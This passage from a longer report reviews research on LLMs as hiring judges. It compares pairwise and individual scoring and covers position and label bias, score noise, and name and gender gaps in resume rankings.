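| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Individual scoring did better than pairwise comparison on every set of misleading pairs and worse on every set of ordinary pairs. Ties may explain part of its worse results on the ordinary pairs, where the scores were whole numbers. But on a third collection, with finer scores and no ties, pairwise comparison still did better (93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o).

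The advantage on misleading pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 2 points for GPT-4o, so it may have disappeared in current models. The evidence about length and tone is also indirect, because the misleading answers were attractive in various ways and nobody varied length or tone alone.

When Jeong and colleagues asked the model to explain its choices and read 100 of the wrong ones, they found that in 64 it had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. PREPAIR is meant to make better use of such observations. The model first sees one answer alone and writes an assessment of it, without a score. It does the same for the other answer in a separate prompt. It then chooses between them in a final prompt that contains both answers and both assessments. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 37.6% on the misleading pairs when it wrote both assessments in a single prompt, against 54.2% with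 separate prompts. Separating the prompts made no difference for GPT-4o.

PREPAIR adds 100 calls for 100 applicants, because the program can reuse each applicant's assessment in every comparison. The final prompt still shows two candidates in some order, so the model does not judge each one independently.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran the more direct test. Four open models, two small and two large, first chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and about 9% under individual scoring. The three styles worked about equally well, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

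Individual scores may be less affected by style partly because they are too coarse to register it. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, individual scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise comparison produced a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. A scale that hides small differences in style will also hide small differences in quality, as in Landesberg's result, where comparison correctly separated many answers with tied scores. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also took an answer that broke one or two of three formatting instructions, made it sound more assertive, and compared it with one that followed all three. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while individual scores ranked the correct answer higher about as often as before.

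In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of good answers, each pair 50 times by scoring and 50 times by direct comparison. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet in direct comparison the models usually named a winner. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the model's own majority verdict. Scores averaged above 9, which left little room for a gap, so some of those winners may have been better.

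All three studies find that comparative judgments reflect differences that individual scores miss. Jeong and colleagues show that this helps on ordinary pairs but hurts when the most visible difference is misleading. Comparison could help or hurt with resumes, because applicants differ in substance but also work hard on presentation.

### Ties and coarse scales

The clearest test of scales on actual resumes is *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026). It used 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, the researchers used Castleman and colleagues' method to make stronger and weaker versions of a base resume, changing one to three qualifications at a time. This produced 210 resumes. Fifteen people with knowledge of the fields checked a sample of the resume pairs and agreed with the intended order in about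 80% of their judgments.

Four open models then judged each resume alone, 20 times in each format, at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs for which the average answer moved in the right direction after a single change.

| Model | Required removed: yes/no | Required removed: 1–5 | Required removed: 0–100 | Preferred added: yes/no | Preferred added: 1–5 | Preferred added: 0–100 |
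|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 64 | 86 | 14 | 21 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 93 | 79 | 29 | 57 | 86 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 43 | 79 | 0 | 14 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 79 | 100 | 0 | 21 | 93 |

A yes-or-no question discards most of the information. Nemotron was never less likely to shortlist an applicant who lacked one of the job's requirements. The low figures for added qualifications are weaker evidence against the yes-or-no question, because a resume that already gets a yes every time can't score higher. The 0–100 scale was usually the most sensitive, but the test overstates its sensitivity. It counts any change in the average of 20 answers, however small, so random variation alone would move the score in the right direction about half the time. Nemotron's 57% for an added qualification is barely above that.

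A fine scale also leaves the employer to decide what a score means. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. So a score of 60 would usually go with a yes from MiniMax and a no from DeepSeek.

For the software engineer, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. These scores would rank the three versions correctly, but the model's yes-or-no answers couldn't distinguish them because it shortlisted all three every time.

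### The same resume, a different score

Privacy International tested whether Manatal and Talenteria always give the same CV the same score. It created ten identical vacancies for a technologist and ten applicants with identical CVs. Each applicant applied to one vacancy, as a real person would, and then all ten applied to the first vacancy. Privacy International repeated the test for a legal officer role.

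Both products gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The investigators also had ChatGPT write a CV using the wording of the job description. This CV scored higher than the human-written one, although it left out the names of employers and universities. A bias toward polished writing, or toward the job description's own phrases, evidently also affects scores when each CV is judged alone.

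This test is small, and it isn't clear how much of Talenteria's scoring ChatGPT does. Either product might also be comparing applicants internally. But the test does show that the instability can reach real recruiters.

A newer model may score less consistently than an older one. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same score on every run, and no student's score varied by more than one point. GPT-5 did so for only 13%, and one student's score varied by five points. This is probably because GPT-4.1 ran at temperature 0, while the GPT-5 models in the test don't accept a temperature below 1.

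Such noise can reverse the order of two applicants. In Yagubyan's figures, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Suppose Berger's long-run average is half a point above Calloway's. If each is scored once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. If the errors are roughly normal, Calloway comes out ahead about 28% of the time. With nine scores for each applicant, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to a third of that, and Calloway comes out ahead about 4% of the time. Scoring 100 applicants nine times each takes 900 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900.

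Scoring a candidate several times and averaging the results removes only the random part of the error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scoring essays were highly consistent at temperature 0, but each was biased in its own direction. If a model marks every applicant one point too low, the ranking doesn't change, and the error matters only if there is a fixed cut-off. If it marks down only certain kinds of applicant, the ranking can change, and averaging makes the error more consistent.

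### Demographic gaps without a rival in view

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind of bias. They adapted a method from labour economics in which researchers send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. For each of about 6,000 entry-level job postings in the United States, they wrote four pairs of profiles, with a typically Black name on one profile in each pair and a typically white name on the other. Fourteen models, run at temperature 0, saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged both profiles in each of 24,024 pairs.

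GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. In the field experiment on which the test was modelled, human employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

The thirteen models tested for gender bias showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either test.

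An average gap near zero can hide many differences between individual answers, as first-place rates can in a swap test. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named profile gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named one does, and N the total number of pairs. The gap is (b − c) / N. For GPT-5.4-mini, b was 871 and c was 904, which gives a gap of −0.14 percentage points. But the model gave the two otherwise identical profiles different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. Some of this may be a preference for particular names, like Claude 3 Haiku's for Christopher Taylor, and some may be instability. Separating the two would require pairs with two names from the same group, which the experiment doesn't have.

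Roy and colleagues tested whether names affected the 0–100 scores that models gave resumes. In their Indian test, each resume appeared under 80 names, and surnames associated with protected castes made no significant difference overall. Their second test used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron showed 29. For example, it gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's resume a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

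The scores for a single resume could differ much more. GPT-OSS gave a weakened version of one software engineer's resume 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The cut-off that matched the model's own decisions, 73, fell between the two scores. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases afterwards, so they don't show how often gaps this large occur.

### What individual scoring has to beat

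Individual scores have their own noise and bias, so the case for using them depends on comparison being worse. Roy and colleagues' pairwise test suggests that it can be. All four models picked the stronger resume more often when it came second, Nemotron 58% more often and DeepSeek 45% more often. When the stronger resume came first, these two models picked it less than half the time, though some of the misses may have been ties, which the prompt allowed. With four resumes in the prompt, the strongest did best when it was listed last and worse the closer it was to the top.

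The order effect can be smaller. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five other 2026 models rank four applicants at a time, and being listed first improved an applicant's rank by only 0.11 places. That was still at least comparable to any demographic effect they found.

None of these figures is directly comparable with the noise in a score. An employer needs to know how often each format ranks a worse applicant above a better one. In individual scoring, this can result from ties that the program breaks by application date, random variation between runs, and any demographic gap. In comparison, it can result from order, surface polish, demographic signals that may count for more side by side, and weaker candidates whose presence changes the winner. A fair test would put the same resumes through both formats with the same number of calls, because nine scores per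 applicant are much steadier than one, and a comparison in both orders is steadier than a comparison in one.

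## Does order settle ties or overturn real preferences?

Suppose a model compares Calloway and Berger and picks whichever resume comes first. It may rate the two equally and pick the first because the prompt requires a name. That choice is arbitrary, and the rejected candidate has a fair complaint, but the water utility loses nothing. Or the model may rate Berger a little higher, but the advantage of coming first outweighs the difference. The utility then hires the weaker candidate whenever Calloway's resume comes first.

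A simple swap test can't tell tie-breaking from this kind of distortion, because each candidate wins once either way.

Both explanations concern the model's preferences, which may not match the candidates' actual merits. If Berger is the better planner and the model doesn't detect this, choosing by order harms the utility, though no more than tossing a coin would.

### Order matters most between close options

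The best evidence that order settles ties comes from *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024). They had 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta judge pairs of answers to general questions and to software development tasks. Each pair compared one of about 40 systems with a fixed reference, and the models saw it in both orders. On the development tasks, they could also declare a tie.

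The study uses three measures. Repetition stability checks for plain randomness: the model gets the same prompt three times at temperature 1, and the measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. Position consistency is the share of pairs whose winner survives the swap. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 if the first answer always wins to 1 if the second always does. Shi and colleagues build it from p, the number of pairs in which the two verdicts lean towards first place, and r, the number in which they lean towards second place:

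r × r / (r + p) − p × p / (r + p)

This simplifies to r − p. Rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 is the same as dividing by the number of pairs. A fairness of −0.12 therefore means that pairs leaning towards first place outnumber those leaning towards second place by 12 in every 100 pairs.

The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | General questions: stability | General questions: consistency | General questions: fairness | Development: stability | Development: consistency | Development: fairness |
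|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The better models almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated in the same order, but they changed their verdict on roughly a fifth of the pairs when the order changed, so randomness can't explain the changes. Repeatability doesn't show that a model's judgment is sound, since a model that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small open model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the models tested, at 0.992, and was also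 among the most order-biased.

The direction of the bias depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no lean on general questions but leaned clearly towards the second answer on development tasks, so an employer can't measure the bias on one kind of material and assume it holds for resumes. The bias also varies between models from the same company. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, a split that chance could easily produce.

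The most relevant result for tie-breaking is that Shi and colleagues found more consistent judgments when the gap in quality was larger. They measured the gap as the distance between a system's win rate and 50%, counting a consistent win as 1 and a tie or a flipped pair as one half. The pattern held for every model and on both sets of tasks, while the length of the answers hardly mattered. On more than half of the general questions, at least 80% of the 15 models agreed, and order bias was worst on the few that divided them. Shi and colleagues note that exceptions to the pattern are common.

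Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because low consistency forces the estimated gap to be small. A flipped pair counts as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 80 of 100 pairs flip and one system wins the other 20, its win rate is (20 + 40) / 100, or 60%. With that many flips, the win rate can't be more than 10 points above 50%, however much better that system's answers are.

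In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) controlled how difficult each choice was. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Order had almost no effect when the prompt included the passage containing the answer. It mattered more when they removed the passage, and most when they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. Order also had a marked effect in two datasets that call for subjective judgment: pairs of answers that people had rated differently, and pairs of online arguments of which only one had changed the reader's mind. Choosing between resumes is more like these judgments than like finding an answer in a passage.

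Order seems to have little effect when a model's preference is strong enough. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which academics should get access they had requested. The order of the options significantly affected how often the models chose PhD candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. But the GPT model chose a PhD candidate in all but one of its decisions, so order can hardly have affected its choices.

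Order may still overturn real preferences. If being listed first gives a candidate a small bonus, that bonus would overturn small differences and leave large ones alone. Order would then matter most between close candidates, just as it does under tie-breaking. The two explanations predict different results only when the model has a slight but real preference. Finding such a preference requires asking the model to make the same comparison many times, with each candidate in each position equally often.

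### Strong candidates, weak candidates and the middle place

Yin and colleagues designed their study to look for such preferences. GPT-4o-mini wrote sets of four resumes for each of four jobs: mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist and real estate agent. The resumes in each set declined in quality from Best to Good, Mediocre and Weak, and every comparison was between resumes at the same level.

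Yin and colleagues wanted to compare closely matched resumes. For each model, job and level, they kept three resumes that each won in at least one of the six possible orders. From those three, they chose a pair in which neither resume consistently beat the other. The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked it to reply with only the name of the stronger candidate, so the model had to choose one.

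The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to each place at temperature 1, averaged over the four jobs.

| Model | Level | Pairs: first / second | Threes: first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Best | 100 / 0 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Good | 23 / 77 | 8 / 86 / 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mediocre | 3 / 97 | 2 / 92 / 6 |
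| GPT-4o-mini | Weak | 0 / 100 | 3 / 82 / 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Best | 63 / 37 | 52 / 20 / 28 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Good | 11 / 89 | 29 / 47 / 24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mediocre | 1 / 99 | 6 / 36 / 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Weak | 0 / 100 | 2 / 24 / 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | Best | 82 / 18 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | Good | 83 / 17 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mediocre | 8 / 92 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | Weak | 0 / 100 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

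All three models favoured the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku switched to favouring the second below the Best level, and Llama switched below Good. Pooling the levels would hide most of this pattern. Across all four levels, Llama picked the first resume 43% of the time, which looks nearly neutral, but it picked the position it favoured at each level in 89% of comparisons.

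With three candidates, the one listed first again did best at the top level. At the other levels, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle candidate in the list at least 82% of the time. Yin and colleagues call this centrality bias and know of no earlier report of it in people or models. Claude 3 Haiku showed a milder form at the Good level, and Llama never picked the candidate listed second most often.

Resumes include names, employers and other details that might interfere, so Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with paint colours for a child's room. The colours also came in four levels, from pleasant blues down to shades such as onyx and charcoal. When models compared two colours, their preference showed the same shift from the first position to the second. At temperature 0, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. A small trial with four colours also found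 strong preferences for particular positions.

Some of the effect in the resume test could be label bias, because the prompt headed the two resumes "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2". Labels can have a large effect. *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (Columbia Business School, 2025) describes experiments by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which older GPT and Llama models judged which of two sets of items was more like a third. The models chose the first option 63% of the time, and the option labeled B over the one labeled C 74% of the time. Labels can't explain the effect in the colour test, because that prompt named one colour and then the other without labeling them.

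Nobody has a full explanation for the switch. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard learned in training, and would overrate the first option if it is above that standard and underrate it if it is below. They concede that this does not explain the preference for the middle position.

### Preferences that order can hide

To separate ties from distorted preferences, Yin and colleagues measure P(a, T), the share of comparisons with candidate b that candidate a wins at temperature T when a is listed first in half of them and second in the other half. At temperature 0 the model's answers barely vary, so P(a, 0) is about 1 if a wins in both orders and about 0.5 if the same position wins in both. Comparisons at temperature 1 then show whether the position effect hides a preference.

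| Type of preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | P(a, 0) ≈ 1 | P(a, 1) > 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for a | P(a, 0) ≈ 0.5 | P(a, 1) > 0.5 |
| Indifference | P(a, 0) ≈ 0.5 | P(a, 1) = 0.5 |

A fragile preference is a real preference that order can reverse. A robust one survives the swap.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the fragile case with invented numbers. The model scores Calloway at 5 and Berger at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the candidate listed first wins in both orders, Calloway by 5.2 to 5.1 and Berger by 5.3 to 5. Since each candidate wins once, the model appears to have no preference between them.

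At temperature 1, the example adds random noise to the first candidate's value, with every amount between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. When Calloway is first, she wins if 5.2 plus the noise is at least 5.1, which means that the noise must be −0.1 or higher. That part of the range is 0.5 wide out of 0.8, so her chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and Berger's is 0.375. When Berger is first, he wins if the noise is −0.3 or higher, and his chance is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Averaged over the two orders, Berger wins

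(0.375 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.625,

or 62.5% of the time. First place still wins 75% of the comparisons, but the preference for Berger is now visible.

The first-place bonus drops out of this average. If d is the difference in value between the two candidates and the noise runs from −w to w, the better candidate wins a share of

1/2 + d / (2w)

as long as the noise is wide enough to change the result in either order. Here that gives 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.625 again. But if the bonus were 0.6, no amount of noise in the range could make the first candidate lose, and each candidate would win exactly half the time. The model would still value Berger more, and the test would classify it as indifferent.

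Yin and colleagues ran this test on one pair of resumes for each model and level, 12 pairs in all. They used two names between which the models had shown little preference, and collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1, with names and places balanced. Five of the 12 pairs showed a statistically significant preference:

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 / 50 | **57 / 43** | **43 / 57** | 51 / 49 |
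| Claude 3 Haiku | 49 / 51 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | **57 / 43** | 48 / 52 | **66 / 34** | **54 / 46** |

Each cell gives the percentage of wins for the two resumes, with significant preferences in bold. Llama's result at the Weak level could be due to chance, because it only just passes the usual significance threshold and the table includes 12 tests. The other four significant preferences are too clear to be due to chance. Among the colours, eight of 12 pairs showed a preference. So order sometimes overturns a preference, and tie-breaking can't fully explain its effect.

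The seven other resume pairs are weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini almost always picked the first resume at the Best level and the second at the Weak level, and Claude 3 Haiku almost always picked the second at its two lowest levels. When position always decides the winner, each resume wins half the time regardless of which one the model prefers, so four of the seven ties can't show whether the model has a preference. Claude 3 Haiku's tie at the Best level is more convincing, because the second resume won only 37% of the time there and a preference could have affected the result.

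This problem may be worse in other models. The method only works if answers vary at temperature 1, and in Shi and colleagues' tests GPT-4o repeated its answer at least 98% of the time at that setting.

Yin and colleagues showed that order can reverse which resume the model prefers, but they did not measure how much worse the resulting hires would be. Most of the preferences were slight, and in the example the employer's loss can never exceed the bonus for first place, because a resume with a larger advantage would win in both orders. "Better" also means better according to the model's own repeated choices. The study did not ask recruiters which resume was stronger, and both resumes came from the same quality level.

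### Order against gender and names

Yin and colleagues also tested order against gender by giving the same resumes to one man and one woman in 1,024 comparisons per model. They defined the favoured place at each level as the one that won more often when both candidates were the same gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in that place in 92.8% of the mixed-gender pairs and 93.6% of the same-gender pairs. The figures were 84.3% and 87.6% for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86.5% and 89.2% for Llama. The Llama figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its main text gives 72.3% for the mixed-gender pairs.

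When order did not fully determine the choice, gender also had an effect, in favour of women. At the Good level, GPT-4o-mini usually picked the second resume, but a woman in first place won 40.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a man in first place. At the Best level, Claude 3 Haiku chose the woman in 71% of the pairs and the first resume in 55%, the only case in which gender had a larger effect than order. At the Weak level, GPT-4o-mini always picked the second resume, so men and women each won half of the comparisons, which does not show that the model was neutral about gender.

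The preference for particular names could also outweigh order. In three-candidate comparisons, each of 30 common white American names appeared 96 times and would have won about 32 times if the model had no preference among names. Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. That difference is large, though some of it may come from the resumes, which Yin and colleagues assigned to names at random.

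GPT-4o-mini picked each name between 24 and 38 times, and Yin and colleagues conclude that it had little or no name bias when choosing among three candidates. But position bias could also explain this result. The model nearly always chose by position at temperature 1, and a name that appears in all six orders is in the winning position in two of them, so the name would win a third of the time even if the model strongly preferred other names. In pairs, where Yin and colleagues ran extra comparisons and excluded those in which one resume dominated, GPT-4o-mini showed a small preference among the men's names.

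Names can also make a resume look better than it is. If resume X beats resume Y in both orders when X carries one name, but the order decides the winner when the names are swapped, X wins (100% + 50%) / 2, or 75% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the resumes would see a solid preference for X, even though part of it comes from the name.

### How far the results carry

The three models are all small and date from 2024. Llama 3 8B may be especially unrepresentative. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), it gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs of answers when their order changed. Qwen 3 4B, a newer model half its size, did so on 44.4%, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model from 2025, did so on 25.3%.

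Size alone does not remove the effect. Yin and colleagues gave the pairs of colours to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, and it picked the first colour 91% of the time at the top level, then 16%, 4% and 2% at the lower ones. This bias is at least as strong as the small models' bias. The same model usually picked the better resume in Castleman and colleagues' test. These findings are compatible because the colours were similar in appeal, while one resume in each pair was objectively better. A better model may well detect more differences, so order would decide fewer pairs, but the model could still choose by position in the rest.

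The resumes and the prompt limit what employers can conclude from these results. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the resumes, and the prompt contained no job advertisement, so the models had no list of requirements to check the candidates against. The main experiment used only one pair of resumes per job and level, so its 768 comparisons per model repeat the same 16 pairs under different names. Other resumes might give different rates.

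Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither resume consistently won, so their results describe close contests but can't show how common those are in a real applicant pool. Among a hundred applicants, most pairs may be uneven enough that the same resume would win in either order. But employers usually narrow the pool to a few finalists with similar qualifications, as Rozado (2026) points out in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Comparisons between those finalists decide who gets the job, and they resemble the ones that Yin and colleagues chose.

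Other hiring studies confirm that order matters. Rozado reports that Puutio and Lin (2025) found ChatGPT favoured the first resume it processed. In Rozado's own experiment, 22 models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. These results don't show whether order settled ties or overturned real preferences. Unless the models regarded most of the resumes in these two studies as strong, the general preference for the first candidate also fits poorly with Yin and colleagues' results for weak resumes.

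A second study, Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had twenty models choose between two people in 24 situations. In half of the situations, being chosen brought a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. In the other half it brought a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models chose the first person listed in 57.2% of the beneficial choices, while order had little or no effect on the harmful ones. This suggests that the same kind of model may favour the first person for some kinds of choice and not for others. But opposite biases in different models or situations could also cancel out in the average for harmful choices, as they do across Llama's four levels. The models that Rozado names, which include GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

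Few studies test order effects in later models, partly because many researchers treat order as a nuisance and randomise it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), for example, randomises order when testing whether models prefer resume summaries they wrote themselves. This prevents the effect of position from favouring one group of summaries, but leaves the size of that effect unknown.

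The main exception is Roy and colleagues' pairwise test from November 2026, in which newer open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger resume more often when it came second. This is more worrying for an employer than a biased choice between equals, because the better applicant can lose by coming first. But it doesn't prove that order overturned a real preference, since a model that missed the difference in some pairs and then defaulted to the second resume would produce the same gap. DeepSeek's individual scores did usually reflect a single missing requirement, though, so it could often detect such differences.

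To tell whether order settles ties or overturns real preferences in these models, a study would need to present each pair repeatedly in both orders, as Yin and colleagues' follow-up did, but use pairs in which one candidate is known to be better. No published test of order effects in pairwise hiring comparisons appears to cover the leading commercial models released since late 2025.

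## What happens to order effects in longer lists

An employer with fifteen applicants can put every resume in one prompt and ask for a ranking. Most of those resumes will be in the middle of the list, and together they can easily fill 18,000 tokens. Du and Liu ran the most detailed study of order effects in lists of real resumes, and they also tested a rebuilt model that largely ignores order.

### Fifteen resumes in one prompt

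The data came from a human resources company that recommends candidates to employers. They cover about a year and include 1,198 job postings, 29,057 resumes and 30,810 recruiter-approved matches. Each test list contained 15 resumes, labeled A to O. One was an approved match for the job, and the other 14 were drawn at random from resumes with no recorded match to it.

Du and Liu report how often the model ranked the approved resume first. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each list 1 if the approved resume comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and then averages the scores.

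| Model | Ranked first: individual scoring | Ranked first: list | Mean reciprocal rank: individual scoring | Mean reciprocal rank: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 33% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, fine-tuned | 70% | 70% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 62% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Random order | 7% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model from 2024, ranked resumes better when it saw the whole list, which supports comparison. The results for ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model from 2023, are stronger evidence for individual scoring. When it ranked the whole list, it did hardly better than random ordering, but when it scored each resume alone, it ranked the approved one first a third of the time. After fine-tuning on the recruiters' approved matches, it ranked the approved resume first equally often in both formats.

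The large model's gain may come partly from ties, since some of the scores between 0 and 1 that it gave individual resumes may have been equal, whereas a ranked list has no ties. The gain also almost disappears for an employer who interviews five people, because the approved resume made the top five in 83% of lists and in 82% of cases under individual scoring.

Small models do seem to have more trouble with lists. Du and Liu also tested open models that other researchers had trained to reason about search results. One with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) ranked the approved resume first in 53% of lists, and a 32-billion version did so in 71%. A different 7-billion model, which scored resumes one at a time, did so in 65%.

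Lists also use somewhat less text, because the job posting appears only once. In this data, a posting averages 352 tokens and a resume 1,214, so scoring 15 candidates separately takes about 23,500 tokens, while putting them in one list takes about 18,600. The reduction is only about a fifth because resumes make up most of the text in either format.

Accuracy fell in longer lists for both listwise ranking and individual scoring. As lists grew from 10 to 30 resumes, GLM-4-Plus's first-choice rate fell from 70% to 60% with listwise ranking and from 64% to 55% with individual scores. Ranking first is harder against 29 rivals than against nine, so the drop doesn't show that the model reads long lists badly. Some of the results by length are also hard to explain. The untuned small model ranked the approved resume in the top five in 37% of ten-resume lists, below the 50% expected by chance, but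 in 30% of thirty-resume lists, above the 17% expected by chance.

### Moving one resume down the list

Du and Liu measured the effect of position by putting the approved resume in each position from first to fifteenth, while keeping the other 14 in the same relative order. They repeated this with five random sets of candidates for each position.

The untuned small model did well when the approved resume came first. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the resume came later in the list and recovered only slightly at fifteenth place. GLM-4-Plus was more accurate overall, but it also did better when the resume was at either end of the list than in the middle. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle", after earlier experiments in which models overlooked facts in the middle of a long text. Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate, but its accuracy still varied with the resume's position.

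In pairwise comparisons, order matters most when the options are closely matched. The 14 rivals came from the whole pool of resumes, so most were probably poor matches for the job, yet the approved candidate's position in the list still affected the ranking. Candidates who all applied for the same vacancy would usually differ less, so the effect of position could be larger. Some of the 14 may also have suited the job without having been put forward for it, so some apparent errors may not have been bad choices.

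### First place or the letter A

The resume in first place always had the label A in this test, so the good results there could come from the position or the label. Du and Liu separated the two effects by shuffling the labels in every list. The approved resume still moved from first place to fifteenth, but the first resume might now be labeled K and the ninth A. Across many lists, each place gets a similar mix of letters, so any remaining difference between places is position bias.

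With shuffled labels, the fine-tuned small model no longer did well at the first position and favoured it less than the others. Du and Liu conclude that its apparent preference for the first resume was mostly a preference for the label A.

They then tested six of the letters directly. Swapping A and C in an ordinary list would also change another candidate's label. To change only the approved resume's label between tests, they gave it a capital letter and gave the other 14 resumes the small letters a to n. The fine-tuned model did best with A in first place, D in fourth and G in seventh, which match the letters' places in the alphabet. The model had therefore learned to link each letter with a place, not just to favor A, and a candidate benefited when the two matched.

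The model probably linked G with seventh place before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning lists contained only four resumes. It may have learned the link from ordinary text, where lettered lists nearly always run in alphabetical order.

Other models have different label biases. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, with the options labelled ABCD and then DCBA. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B picked A nearly three times as often as expected, wherever A appeared. InternVL2.5-8B was much more balanced. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured C when the labels ran ABCD and D when they ran DCBA. So an employer can't assume that another model's label bias will resemble the one in Du and Liu's test.

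### Why place matters to a model

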